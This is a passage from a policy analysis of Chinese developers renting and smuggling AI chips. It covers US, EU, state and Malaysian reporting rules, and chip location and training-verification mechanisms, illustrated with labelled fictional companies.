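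The upper bound of 9 million rented H100-equivalents is almost certainly far too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total compute. One writer added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies need, and got 2.8 million. The two compared results only after making their estimates, though the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork. If either total is roughly right, Chinese companies can't be renting 9 million.

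Subtracting one estimate of China's total compute from another gives a rough figure near the lower bound. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says its median smuggling estimate would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. ChinaTalk's total, which includes Western clouds, is about 700,000 higher. Some of the difference may come from the two groups' methods rather than rentals.

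One company could account for much of this. Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* describes a reported $7 billion budget for overseas computing, which ByteDance denied having. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 400,000 H100s for a year. The article also says that the United States barred ByteDance from American cloud services, but this contradicts the reporting on Oracle, and there was no such general rule.

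Chinese companies lawfully owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure includes Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones. Most of the lawful supply used to come from Nvidia. In 2024 China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, mainly weaker versions made for the Chinese market, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

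Epoch AI's smuggling estimate starts with documented cases of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allows for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI states 90 percent confidence in its range. Trade figures also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap. In an earlier study, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

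The high figure for Huawei comes from Epoch AI, and the low figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, quotes the latter's estimate as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The conversion used here is about 2.3 H100s per B300.

ChinaTalk argues that the government needs customer checks to know how much computing power China uses. The 2024 proposal would have only partly helped, because it would not have counted the chips ByteDance rents to answer users' questions, or anything ByteDance rents from Aolani.

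### First reactions to the November rule

Nvidia is not known to have commented publicly on the rule. Before BIS issued it, the company began warning customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them to legal trouble, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Nvidia also told its partners that 51 percent of their services should go to non-Chinese clients.

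That condition might keep Chinese customers below half of a data center's capacity, but it does little to keep them below the November threshold. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition while exceeding the threshold almost 15-fold.

Data center operators mostly stressed how little they depend on Chinese AI developers. YTL, a Malaysian company with links to Nvidia, rejected a New York Times report that it had helped transfer chips to China, and said its arrangements comply with local and American rules. It expects demand to keep growing. Investors were more cautious. The Straits Times reported that a banker in Kuala Lumpur had put new deals on hold, and that DayOne and the Australian company Firmus had postponed plans to go public. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity already under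 contract in Southeast Asia might never get built. A Johor state official expected delays but no widespread cancellations.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that operators unwilling to follow American rules "should not operate in Malaysia", and his ministry arranged for data centers to be told not to serve the blacklisted companies. At the same time, he asked Washington whether the license requirement covers services to third parties. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites an estimate by the bank CIMB that, in the worst case, the rule would reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

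According to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks, though Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1 percent of the chips, since most went straight to other countries. In The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the U.S. Justice Department and FBI had done little to assist its investigations, despite repeated requests.

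ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are not known to have responded publicly. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", said it violated understandings between the two governments, and promised "necessary measures" without naming any.

### Does closing the rental route work?

Supporters say that rental undoes the chip controls. Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that rental gives China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The estimates partly support him. If Chinese companies own or have smuggled about 2 million H100-equivalents, renting another 670,000 would increase their computing power by a third. Feith adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages, so the companies would probably use any extra chips.

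The Carnegie Endowment says that leaving the cloud open to Chinese technology companies may give the United States insight into what they are doing, revenue for American providers, and leverage, because the government can threaten to cut off access later. The United States loses all three once those companies have moved to Huawei's chips and Chinese clouds.

The visibility argument is much weaker for Aolani's chips in Malaysia than for chips in the United States. The November rule restricts the rentals that are hardest for Washington to observe and doesn't apply to the easiest ones. A reporting requirement for data centers in the United States would address the critics' concern better than unrestricted rental abroad.

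Huawei cannot quickly make enough AI chips to replace 670,000 rented H100s, because it lacks memory chips. In the short run, Chinese developers would have to make do with less computing power, smuggle more chips, or rent chips inside the United States. Over several years, guaranteed customers would help Huawei pay for more production and better software.

US policy on chip sales to China could cancel out the effect. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow up to one million chips, mostly H200s, to be exported to China. Together they would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these sales could more than replace 670,000 rented H100s. None of the approved chips had shipped as of November.

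Both sides can cite the lag of Chinese models as evidence. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The computing used for leading models doubled about every six months, so a 7-month lag corresponds to a little more than a twofold difference in computing. The United States' lead over China in total computing power is far larger than that, so something other than the total number of chips must be keeping Chinese developers close.

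Rented chips may be part of the explanation, but so may distillation, better training methods, smuggling, or a decision to concentrate scarce chips on a few models. For nearly all of this period the United States restricted chip sales but allowed rentals, so supporters of the new rule can argue that rentals kept the gap short, while critics can argue that the sales controls preserved a gap even with rentals allowed. The comparison also covers only released models, and companies may withhold their best models for months.

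Researchers can't yet judge the rule's effect from released models, because developers trained nearly all of them before it took effect. If the gap widens in 2027, researchers will have to separate the effect of lost rentals from the effects of H200 sales and Huawei's production. To do that, they would need to know which Chinese models were trained on rented chips, and no public record lists them.

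## Who else could report: developers, host countries and the chips themselves

Compute providers, developers and the countries that host the data centers could each supply part of such a list. Chip designers can also add features that produce evidence of a chip's location and use. These sources have different information, and a government can compel some of them much more easily than others.

### American developers under Order 14110

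A developer knows its plans before any provider does. Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 therefore required companies developing the largest models to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

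In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. Companies would have told BIS whether they planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a cluster above the order's speed threshold. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

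These reports could have reached the government months before training began, while Prairie Cloud's report on Qinghe, the fictional Chinese customer, would have been due about two weeks before. But the rule would have applied only to U.S. persons, so it would have covered the Beijing developer's Delaware subsidiary but not the developer itself when it trained at home or in Malaysia. BIS never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

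### Why a foreign developer might report to Brussels

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after learning that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, so they can notify the Commission before the model is finished. They must also keep a record of the computing power and training time, which the Commission can demand.

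A foreign developer has to appoint a representative in the EU before offering such a model there. The European Commission has no inspectors in Beijing, but it can restrict the model's sale or fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

This works only as long as the developer values the European market more than secrecy. Suppose Qinghe has worldwide sales of 2 billion euros and earns a profit of 10 million a year in Europe. It could be fined up to 60 million euros for failing to notify, but it can avoid both the fine and the notification by leaving the European market and giving up the 10 million a year.

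The duty doesn't apply to a model that is never offered in Europe, such as one for the Chinese military or for an app that serves only users in China. A developer can also train a model for the Chinese market, decide a year later to sell it in Europe, and notify the Commission then. The Commission would have trouble proving that the developer had planned to sell it in Europe all along.

According to the guidelines, posting an open-weight model in a public repository places it on the EU market. If the license clearly excludes use in the EU, a European company that builds the model into its product may take over the developer's duties. But that company can report the size of the training run only if the original developer has disclosed it.

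### State laws and South Korea

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to publish certain information before releasing a model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to register and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires notice that a training run has begun.

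Both could apply to a foreign company that does business in the state. ByteDance has offices and customers in California, so the state can take it to court far more easily than a developer that operates only in China. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets safety requirements for very large models. It requires large foreign AI companies with enough Korean business to appoint a local representative.

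A dishonest developer could understate the size of its run, and a regulator would need the provider's records to notice. If Qinghe told the Commission that it had used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold, Prairie Cloud's bill for 72 million chip-hours would imply that the chips had run at less than 4 percent of their rated speed. Qinghe would have to explain what else it had used the chips for, but the Commission doesn't automatically receive Prairie Cloud's bills.

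### Customer checks in California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have put duties on developers and on the operators of computing clusters that had fast internal networks and a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to log each access, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

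The bill treated American and foreign customers alike, so an operator wouldn't have needed to work out who controlled a Delaware company before deciding whether the rules applied. But operators only had to keep records, not file reports, so the state attorney general would have needed to know which operator to ask before demanding them. Qinghe's 20,000 chips would have been covered only if they were part of a connected cluster about five times that size.

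Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 left out the rules for clusters.

### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Malaysia can compel data centers in the country to answer questions, while the United States can do so only by threatening their chip supply. So far Malaysia has asked few questions. *The Straits Times* reports in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* that Malaysia doesn't license imports of AI chips or require data centers to identify their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country.

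On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centers disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who operates the data centers, which large cloud companies are behind them and where they are, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari said some tenants of Malaysian data centers had imported GPUs and later re-exported them.

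The plan soon narrowed. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that operators will have to declare only chips subject to U.S. export controls. If a Chinese company trained a model on Huawei chips in Johor, those chips might therefore show up in the electricity figures but not in the chip count. The ministry did not yet have details about operators' Chinese customers but expected to collect customer information under the new requirements. The government expects to introduce the data center bill in 2027.

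Electricity use is a weak check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips don't always draw their rated power, and that other equipment in the building uses electricity too. Suppose Selat Compute, the fictional Malaysian operator, declares 2,000 B200s rated at 1,000 watts each. If all 2,000 average 70 percent of rated power, they draw 1.4 megawatts in total. If Selat secretly ships 600 to China and runs the other 1,400 at full power, the total is the same.

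A count at the border has a similar weakness. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that servers found in a Shanghai data center had first gone to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. An accurate import record would have revealed the diversion only if someone had later gone to count the servers. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether officials would inspect sites or collect serial numbers.

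Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, said that most operators had signed them with their clients, and recommended a confidential reporting system.

### Other host countries and their view of U.S. rules

Europe already collects some comparable information, though for other reasons. Under the EU's energy efficiency rules, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their electricity use and other figures every year. A site reaches that level with about 390 H100s, about half the number set as the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But operators don't have to identify their customers or the chips at their sites. Norway has required data center operators to register since 2025, partly so the government knows who owns the sites and what services they provide.

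No host country is known to require data centers to report training runs by foreign customers. Most host countries welcome the business. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times.

Malaysia has cooperated with Washington while keeping to its own law. Johari said that American officials could ask his government to confirm facts about a data center, so they would need to know which one to ask about. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he also said he could not see what law Malaysia would use to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, if it had bought the chips for its own data centers. The ministry later denied having cleared the company. Johari has also asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs,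 since the seller may know more than the host government.

The US government is also pressing host countries. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule and might respond with import restrictions. Europeans have objected to American rules that affected their own chip supply, as the European Commission did with the Diffusion Rule in January 2025.

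### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is by answering messages from a landmark, which is a server in a known place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the delay in the reply gives an estimate of the chip's distance from the landmark, and how several landmarks narrow down its location.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends one of Selat's chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, no one can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark measures the time t between sending and receiving. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d has an upper limit:

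d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The time is halved because the signal travels both ways.

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers from Singapore. It could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, but not on the Chinese mainland or the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers away. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,750 kilometers away, a range that includes southern China. The longer delay doesn't show that the chip has moved, since a busy network could also cause it.

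Inspectors can estimate a chip's distance more precisely from typical internet speeds, but this method is easier to cheat. Suppose they assume that each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to 60 kilometers of distance. A direct private fiber line could carry messages to a chip 2,000 kilometers away and back in about 20 milliseconds, so the chip would appear to be only 1,200 kilometers away. The limit based on the speed of light doesn't have this problem.

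Both methods fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because a small computer in Johor could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make these checks much more trustworthy. It also describes how a device could prove that it is in a permitted area without revealing exactly where it is.

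*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method only works once the chips are installed and connected, so it can't detect smuggling during shipping.

Chips that stop responding can also be informative. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or nine in every 2,000. If 600 of Selat's 2,000 chips stopped responding, hardware failure would be an unlikely explanation. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If 600 of the 2,000 were in China, a random request for ten chips would have a 97 percent chance of including at least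 one of them.

But if a developer in Beijing trains a model on chips that never leave Malaysia, every location check will come back clean.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version of the delay method for the H100. The largest known practical trial of location tracking is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that the company now requires specialist cloud firms outside the United States to use. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, few compared with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022.

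The operator installs a program that sends measurements from its servers to Nvidia's cloud service (NVIDIA, 2026). The program can't switch off a chip. It was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

Nvidia's new requirement partly answers that criticism. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The software also runs on computers the operator controls, and there is no known public test of how well it resists deception by the operator.

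### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His original bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

A version from June 2026 is more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can show whether chips have been illegally diverted. Location checks based on signal delay would count, as would regular on-site audits or confirmations from American companies that keep control of their chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware, and its requirements do not apply to chips in the United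 States. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage.

Under one provision, the department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and "current end-user", and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. If the department counted remote customers as end users, the record would include the developer in Beijing who rents the chips, but it would not show whether that developer was training a model.

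The act is among the measures that congressional leaders agreed to add to the pending defense bill, with minimal changes, according to Eastland.

### Chips that keep a record of training

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training itself. Its title refers to a language model from DeepMind. The proposal works as follows:

1. From time to time, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the snapshot. Anyone who has the weights can check that they match the hash, but no one can work out the weights from it.
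2. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes. The developer has to show which training run produced each set of weights.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats short parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.

Inspectors need to examine only a small sample of chips. If 1 percent of a country's chips took part in a run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The chance is about the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million.

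To disguise a large run as a small one, a developer would have to invent a training history that used less compute but ended in the same weights. This should be difficult, but researchers have fooled some early methods of proving how a model was trained. The inspectors also need a reliable list of chips to sample from. If Qinghe trained on smuggled chips missing from the list, the inspectors would never check them.

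No government or chip maker is known to use Shavit's system. The United States could require American chip designers to add it to new products, but it has no simple way to make foreign owners install it on existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that new chips would take more than a year to make up most of the computing power in use, and notes that old chips must be found before they can be updated.

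### Would anyone trust such chips?

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland. Nvidia has since decided to require its own tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

The security objection is more serious. Any feature that lets outsiders communicate with a chip gives hackers something to attack. Training logs are more sensitive than location data because checking them requires access to a developer's data and methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that security features on chips could reveal more than other approaches about how the chips are used, but lists unsolved technical problems, including the risk that the supplier can't be trusted. Some chips might have to be replaced.

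Foreign buyers may also fear that Washington will later ask for more than a chip's location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The June text of the Chip Security Act offers some reassurance on kill switches, but a later Congress could change the law, and buyers who aren't reassured could turn to Huawei.

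The table compares the four sources. The ratings are rough judgments and assume that each duty is in force.

| Source | Coverage | Timeliness | Ease of deception | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | Rented chips, if the government can regulate the provider | Good: from the signing of the contract | Hard for chip-hours, easier for identity and purpose | Medium: customer identities and use |
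| Developers | Companies based in the country or selling there | Best: before training starts | Easy without the provider's records | High: plans, security measures and test results |
| Host countries | Data centers on their territory, including foreign-owned ones | Slow: periodic reports or answers to requests | Fairly easy without inspections or customer names | Low for chip counts, medium for customer lists |
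| Chips | Chips with the necessary software; location checks do not detect training | Almost immediate for location, delayed until inspection for logs | Hard if the secret keys and built-in software are secure | Low for location, high for training logs |
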